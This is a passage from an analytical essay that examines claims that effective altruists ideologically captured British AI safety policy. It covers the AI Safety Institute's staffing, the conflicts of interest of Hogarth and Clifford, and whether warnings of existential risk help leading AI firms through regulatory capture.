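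The staff are better evidence for Orlowski than the board, because staff design the tests. The taskforce's first progress report, published in September 2023, described a growing team. Some of the researchers had worked at Microsoft or DeepMind, and others came from three AI safety groups that Open Philanthropy has funded: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research. Jade Leung, who became the institute's chief technology officer, had earlier helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI within Bostrom's institute at Oxford and then worked at OpenAI. She later also advised the Prime Minister on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with a leading role in establishing the institute. Working for organisations that the movement's donors supported does not prove that someone belongs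 to the movement, but it shows how the donors' money could matter in Whitehall without paying anybody there.

Safety advocates answer that few other people had the expertise. The progress report supports this. In it, the taskforce claimed to have increased the state's expertise in frontier AI tenfold in 11 weeks by hiring researchers with a combined 50 years' experience. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible, told MPs that the department had worried about attracting capable people at all. In Washington, both supporters and critics of the Horizon fellowships told *Politico* that the network had grown because Congress had so few technical staff.

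This reply is true but incomplete. Few people studied catastrophic risk from AI before 2023, and many of those who did had depended on Open Philanthropy or similar donors, because hardly anyone else would pay for it. The donors had therefore helped to decide who would count as an expert when a government needed one. More people studied bias, privacy and misinformation. The Citizens asked why the taskforce had not chosen people with "a different outlook", and the department did not answer. It had said only that all appointments would follow its normal policy on conflicts of interest.

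### Hogarth's investments

In April 2023, two months before Sunak made him chair, Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times*, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, which warned that such AI could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. Neither Byline Times nor The Citizens alleges that he belonged to effective altruism or took its money. He had invested in AI companies and become alarmed by their direction.

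Ian Hogarth's investments were the more obvious problem. When the UK government announced his appointment in June 2023, it said he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, updated in February 2025, records that he sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera at their June 2023 value, so he gained nothing from any later rise in price. He kept a holding in Stability AI but arranged not to gain personally from it. He also agreed not to take part in procurement decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, or share confidential information with outside businesses.

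He remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, on condition that he stayed out of its decisions about companies within the institute's scope. That arrangement depends partly on trust, because a chair cannot forget what he has learned about an industry when he returns to investing. The rules on his direct shareholdings were strict, but a charge of ideological capture concerns his convictions, which those rules could not control. Ministers knew what he believed when they chose him, so his appointment is better evidence that they already took the danger seriously than that he persuaded them to.

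### Clifford, from Downing Street to Anthropic

According to Orlowski, Clifford warned in June 2023 that we had "two years to save the world" from AI. Those words come from a *Times* headline about a television interview. In the interview, Clifford said that the models he expected within two years could pose threats, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, that would kill many people, though not everyone. Asked when machines might surpass human intelligence, he said nobody knew and that two years was at the most bullish end of the forecasts. This was still an alarming warning from an adviser to the Prime Minister, but it concerned misuse and set no deadline for saving the world.

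He was calmer before MPs on 8 November 2023, a week after the summit. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records him saying that "this is not a doom and gloom story" and that the risk from existing models was relatively low. His argument for acting early was about rising investment and did not depend on Bostrom's arithmetic about future lives. OpenAI was rumoured to have spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, and he expected the next generation of models to cost 10 to 100 times as much. More money had reliably produced more capable systems, but even their makers could not predict what those systems would be able to do.

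Clifford also counted bias as a safety risk. He described a demonstration at the summit in which a model gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested that the user was working class. He admitted that the summit had focused particularly on catastrophic risk, so critics who said present harms came second were partly right. When the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked why he would not be working for the new institute, he replied that he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders".

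That remark points to the tie Byline Times had found between Clifford and two of DeepMind's founders. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, in 2017 and again in a £130 million funding round in 2022. Hassabis later appeared in the government's press release welcoming the summit that Clifford helped to organise.

In September 2026 Clifford joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America, while planning to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to a letter from the science minister, McDonald (2026), officials had learned of the plan on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August, including that Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic. Anthropic announced the job on 2 September, and two days later Chi Onwurah, who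 chairs the Commons science committee, called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

On 7 September Clifford said he would leave ARIA so that his new job would not distract from its work (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). *The Guardian* wrote that senior MPs had forced him out, and Stan (2026) observes in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that the facts fit both versions. He agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. Until then, McDonald barred any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic and required the agency to report every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. The original arrangement, which officials had thought workable, ended five days after it became public.

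Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, complained that British start-ups would now compete against the country's best-connected AI lobbyist. That complaint is about corporate access, and it is evidence about effective altruism only if Anthropic counts as part of the movement. Orlowski comes close to treating it that way when he writes that it is tempting to see the company as "an EA vehicle". Some opponents of the AI companies also think the movement and the company are too close. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement is too open to handing the future to AI. But Clifford joined Anthropic three years after the summit, so the job is weak evidence of his motives in 2023. Hiring him did not make the company more obliging either. Within days, Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic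 skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute.

### Why did Sunak change course?

Government policy did change in 2023, but not from the starting point Orlowski describes. He says the 2021 National AI Strategy gave existential risk three paragraphs at the end of a 62-page document and "sensibly concluded" that AI wasn't very likely to harm us. The strategy did give the subject little space, but he is wrong about its conclusion, because it promised to take the long-term risk seriously.

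In March 2023 a white paper proposed leaving AI to existing regulators and mentioned existential risk only in passing. Heale (2023) reported in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* that by 26 October Sunak was talking about humanity "losing control of AI completely" to a superintelligence, though he added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet.

The release of ChatGPT explains the taskforce's timing better than donations do. Effective altruists had funded work on AI risk for years without making it a top priority for any Prime Minister. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ministers could try for themselves, and Sunak announced the taskforce five months later.

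*Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) describes how Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met Sunak in Downing Street in May 2023. The official account of the meeting listed existential threats among the risks discussed. Clarke's article connects the laboratories to effective altruism, but the connection varies greatly between them. Altman had access to Sunak too, yet six months later OpenAI's board, which Orlowski himself describes as full of effective altruism enthusiasts, tried to remove him.

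Less than a week after the Downing Street meeting, hundreds of scientists and technology executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), policymakers were "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit in June. Safety advocates cite the statement as proof that concern reached well beyond their movement, and its signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him. But the Center for AI Safety organised it, a few months after receiving $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. The money helped to gather and publicise the signatures, though it is much less likely to have changed the minds of Bengio and Hinton, two of the field's most eminent scientists.

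Sunak also had his own reasons. He had taken office after Boris Johnson and Liz Truss, with an election due within about two years, and he needed an achievement that people would remember as his. Britain could arrange an international summit quickly, and Clifford told MPs that just putting AI safety on the international agenda would probably have satisfied the organisers. Wanting a legacy explains why Sunak held a summit, but not why he chose extinction as a theme when he could have talked about jobs or medicine. The movement's influence is easier to see in that choice, because people its donors had supported for a decade had an account of the danger ready and could staff a team to study it.

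The influence on wider policy did not last as long as "captured Westminster" implies. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes a later "sharp turn" in British policy, and the AI Now Institute noticed a similar retreat from guardrails more widely. In February 2025, Britain renamed the institute and declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, though the institute continued to study loss of control.

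## Does talk of existential risk protect the leading AI firms?

The largest AI companies might profit from Sunak's concern about extinction, whoever persuaded him of it. Safety rules cost money to obey, and much of the cost is the same for a large company as for a start-up, since both must hire lawyers, write reports and pay testers. An established company can therefore welcome a rule that hurts it slightly but hurts its challengers much more. Many critics of AI safety policy make this accusation, but Orlowski's 2023 columns do not.

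### How a safety rule could keep competitors out

To use invented figures, suppose a rule cost every AI developer £5 million a year. A company with £10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of it on compliance. A company with £10 million would spend 50 per cent, and would probably close.

Exempting small developers reverses the effect. If the rule applied only above £500 million in revenue, the start-up would pay nothing while the giant still paid its 0.05 per cent, which would slightly favour the start-up. A company just above the threshold would still be at a disadvantage, because it would pay about 1 per cent, twenty times the giant's share. California's frontier AI law of September 2025 uses such a threshold, reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

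The high cost of training further reduces any protection that compliance costs give the leading firms. A developer that can spend £1 billion on training a model is unlikely to give up because compliance adds another 0.5 per cent. A licence could harm newcomers more than a fee, since officials can refuse or delay it and may be more inclined to trust companies they already know.

### Stigler, Yandle and the kinds of capture

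The economist George Stigler argued in his classic 1971 account of industry capture that industries acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example by getting the state to control who may enter the market. Later scholars widened the idea. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By that definition, a company that successfully lobbies for weak rules, or for none, has also captured policy.

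Ideological capture requires only that officials adopt a group's beliefs, whether or not an industry is involved. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a mixture of belief and profit that he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South campaigned on moral grounds for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which gave politicians a respectable reason to support them. Bootleggers gained from the same laws, because they could sell illegally while the shops were shut.

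Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in June 2023. He cast people who sincerely fear catastrophe as the Baptists and chief executives who want a protected market as the bootleggers. He had his own interest in the matter, because his venture capital firm invests in start-ups that strict rules might hurt. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture suit their business.

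Orlowski's evidence could support only a claim of ideological capture. He describes donors, believers and officials who came to share the belief, but he never shows a company lobbying for a rule that would shut out its rivals.

### What the companies asked for

The best-known evidence that a leading AI firm sought regulation for its own gain is the testimony of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He proposed an agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. OpenAI led the market at the time, so the proposal was bound to raise suspicion. But six days later the company proposed exempting developers below a high threshold from licences and audits. That would have spared start-ups, but not a rival close to catching up with OpenAI.

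By May 2025 Altman had abandoned the idea, telling senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". OpenAI had also been lobbying for lighter rules in Europe before he first testified. In 2022 it argued to EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, *Time* reported in June 2023. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a Californian safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Because of that threshold, the bill offered them little protection from small competitors, so their opposition mainly shows that they did not want the duties.

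Anthropic is a harder case because it endorsed the Californian law of 2025, and David Sacks accused it of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. The law's $500 million threshold means it does little to shield Anthropic from smaller competitors, but Anthropic could still gain if a law makes its larger rivals adopt practices it already follows. A former congressional staffer described this tactic to Wei and colleagues, saying that a big company gets its existing practices written into law, so it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to match them.

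The staffer was one of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed in January and February 2024. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with government staff, academics and people at think tanks, foundations and campaign groups. None of them worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most were in the United States, and only one interview was with an expert from a British think tank. The researchers showed each interviewee a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. These came up most often:

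- setting the agenda, by steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss (15 interviews);
- direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners (13);
- influence over academics, often through research funding (10);
- control of information, usually by withholding it (9);
- the prestige of technical experts and famous executives (7);
- influence through the media (7).

The numbers show which channels the experts thought important, not how well each one works. Most of the experts worried that companies would obtain weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them were doubtful. One said that AI companies had not yet made a commercial success of their products, which is no longer true. The other said that regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars, an argument that is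 stronger now. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

The interviewees said the companies' favourite arguments were the race with China and the danger of stifling innovation. Both are arguments against rules, and neither concerns extinction. The British expert, however, said that companies hold workshops for policymakers and frame the discussion of which harms matter, which is closer to Orlowski's account. Talk of extinction could help the companies in this way, by taking attention that might have gone to copyright or working conditions, even if it never kept out a rival.

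The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee also warned of regulatory capture. Its February 2024 report, *Large language models and generative AI*, called fears of existential risk exaggerated. Because officials needed the industry's expertise, the committee thought they might also adopt its outlook. It recommended outside criticism and red teams inside the policy process, much as Orlowski had recommended red teams for research projects to a different Lords committee in 2017. In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, a 2025 paper in the journal *AI & Society*, the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued that common proposals for safety rules are easy to capture and show several of the usual warning signs. Both warnings were about rules that governments might write, which companies cannot use against competitors until they exist.

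### Britain still has no frontier AI law

No licensing system followed the Bletchley summit. Sunak had said in October 2023 that Britain would not rush to regulate, and after leaving office he still thought regulation was the wrong course. PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks* reported that some of the pressure for a law came from the technology sector when his government responded to the consultation on its AI white paper in February 2024.

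Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That wording implies a size threshold, so the law would have burdened the leading firms and spared everyone else. In December 2025 a LabourList contributor complained in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* that ministers had still not introduced a bill, and blamed competing priorities.

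Burnham has not set a date either. He told the Liaison Committee on 30 November that agreement on international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days earlier, his government had responded to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' call for a comprehensive AI law by pointing to the work of existing regulators.

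On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected a frontier AI law outright. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that he also opposed requiring tests by law before release. His reason was that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. Officials also fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access if a new regulator is created. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, disagrees and says Parliament can set terms for any AI sold in Britain.

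There is some evidence on how much a law might reduce access to AI models. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the European Union, which has an AI law. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites the figures as a warning against regulation. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so most of the delay must have other causes, and the EU's AI rules may not explain all of the four-point gap.

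Smith was writing about the nearest thing to an exception, a new clause that ministers proposed in October for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. It would treat a developer as a critical supplier if, say, an energy company used its model. Smith objected that Parliament would have perhaps one day to examine the clause, the sort of hurried lawmaking Orlowski expects from a politics of emergency. The bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and the Lords were due to take it up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Burnham has conceded that the bill does not fully deal with AI.

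More than three years of official alarm about extinction have not produced a rule that keeps anyone out of the British market. If such a rule does come, developers of open-weight models are the most likely to suffer. They publish their models for anyone to download and run, often free, and are the cheapest competition the leading American companies face. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants stronger safeguards before a developer releases a model irreversibly, as happens when it publishes the weights. The committee has good reason, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. The safeguards could still protect OpenAI and Anthropic from cheaper rivals, whatever the MPs intended.

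### A different capture of Westminster

Stigler's critics would say that the missing law is itself the sign of capture. In *The silent coup*, a *New Statesman* investigation, Dunn (2026) also concludes that AI captured Westminster, but through the promise of growth.

Dunn places the turning point at a cabinet meeting in November 2024. Keir Starmer's ministers had spent their first months in office discovering how little money they had. At the meeting, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told them that AI could bring economic growth and a faster, more productive state. The Tony Blair Institute had put the possible savings at £37 billion a year, and Peter Kyle later spoke of a "£45bn jackpot". Simon Case, then the cabinet secretary, told Dunn that the presentations made ministers think, "This is the way out of this problem."

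This explains the fate of Labour's bill better than Orlowski's account does. A government strongly influenced by doomsayers would probably not have shelved its promise to regulate the companies they feared. Dunn also found over £476 million in government contracts for AI consultancy, and 60 members of the House of Lords with a declarable interest in an AI company. Sunak has taken advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic. A lobbyist for a large technology company told Dunn that meaningful regulation was a long way off.

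Many of Dunn's sources are anonymous, and he does not show that anyone dropped the bill because a company asked. The same companies could also warn about AI or promise growth, depending on who was in Downing Street. Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, and Altman played Sunak a convincing fake of his own voice early that year. But not all companies liked the warnings. A former official remembers Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, protesting that the government's focus on safety was "putting people off AI".

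### Would the companies invent the danger?

Clegg's complaint raises a doubt about the whole theory, because companies don't usually sell a product by warning that it may kill people. The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the best-known rationalist writers, argues against the theory at length in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026). He rejects three versions of the charge: that the companies want to hype their products, to distract people from present harms, or to have governments ban their competitors.

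He begins with experts who have no company to protect. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Hinton and Bengio now campaign about the danger, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them and runs a $3 billion AI company, isn't worried.

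Alexander overstates Hinton's independence, since Hinton worked at Google until 2023. The survey is stronger evidence, and it is a problem for both Orlowski and believers in a corporate plot, because hundreds of conference researchers are too many to call a fringe and far too many for a few donors to have recruited. Their estimates are still guesses, however many researchers gave them, because nobody has a tested method for calculating the probability of extinction.

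Alexander next argues that Dario Amodei can't have made up his fear of superintelligence to sell Anthropic's products. Amodei was discussing the risk that it would destroy humanity in October 2013, in a 62-page debate, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried publicly about an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could cooperate.

This evidence answers Andreessen by clearing Amodei of a commercial plot, but it doesn't answer Orlowski well because it also puts Amodei close to the movement Orlowski describes. Yudkowsky and other AI safety enthusiasts took part in the 2013 debate, and the 2017 interview was for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, effective altruism's careers service. Cooperation between companies also has a commercial side. Anthropic and OpenAI now talk of coordinating to slow AI down, and if the leading companies agreed to a common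 speed limit that also bound latecomers, they would keep their lead.

Finally, Alexander says that such plots would be "incredibly dumb", and events in Parliament support him. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. UnHerd (2026) reported that Sobel supported it with the companies' own warnings, claiming that their chiefs put the chance of AI ending all human life at between 10 and 25 per cent. Any company that hoped its warnings would bring a comfortable licensing system had given its opponents their best argument for a ban. But Reynolds has no intention of passing a ban, so the warnings have done the companies very little harm in Britain.

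Some people who fear existential risk from AI think effective altruists are too gentle with the industry. Williams argued in November 2026 that the movement had grown too close to AI companies to stop them and that humanists should lead instead. If so, the companies benefit from the movement even without barriers to competitors, because their most expert critics are also their friends, former colleagues and shareholders.

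The case of Jaan Tallinn, who funds safety work and has invested in Anthropic, shows how hard it is to infer motives from financial interests. On 6 December he appeared on the same BBC programme as Reynolds and called for a pause in AI training. A pause could greatly reduce the value of his investment. It could also stop smaller companies from catching up with Anthropic, and he may be sincere either way.
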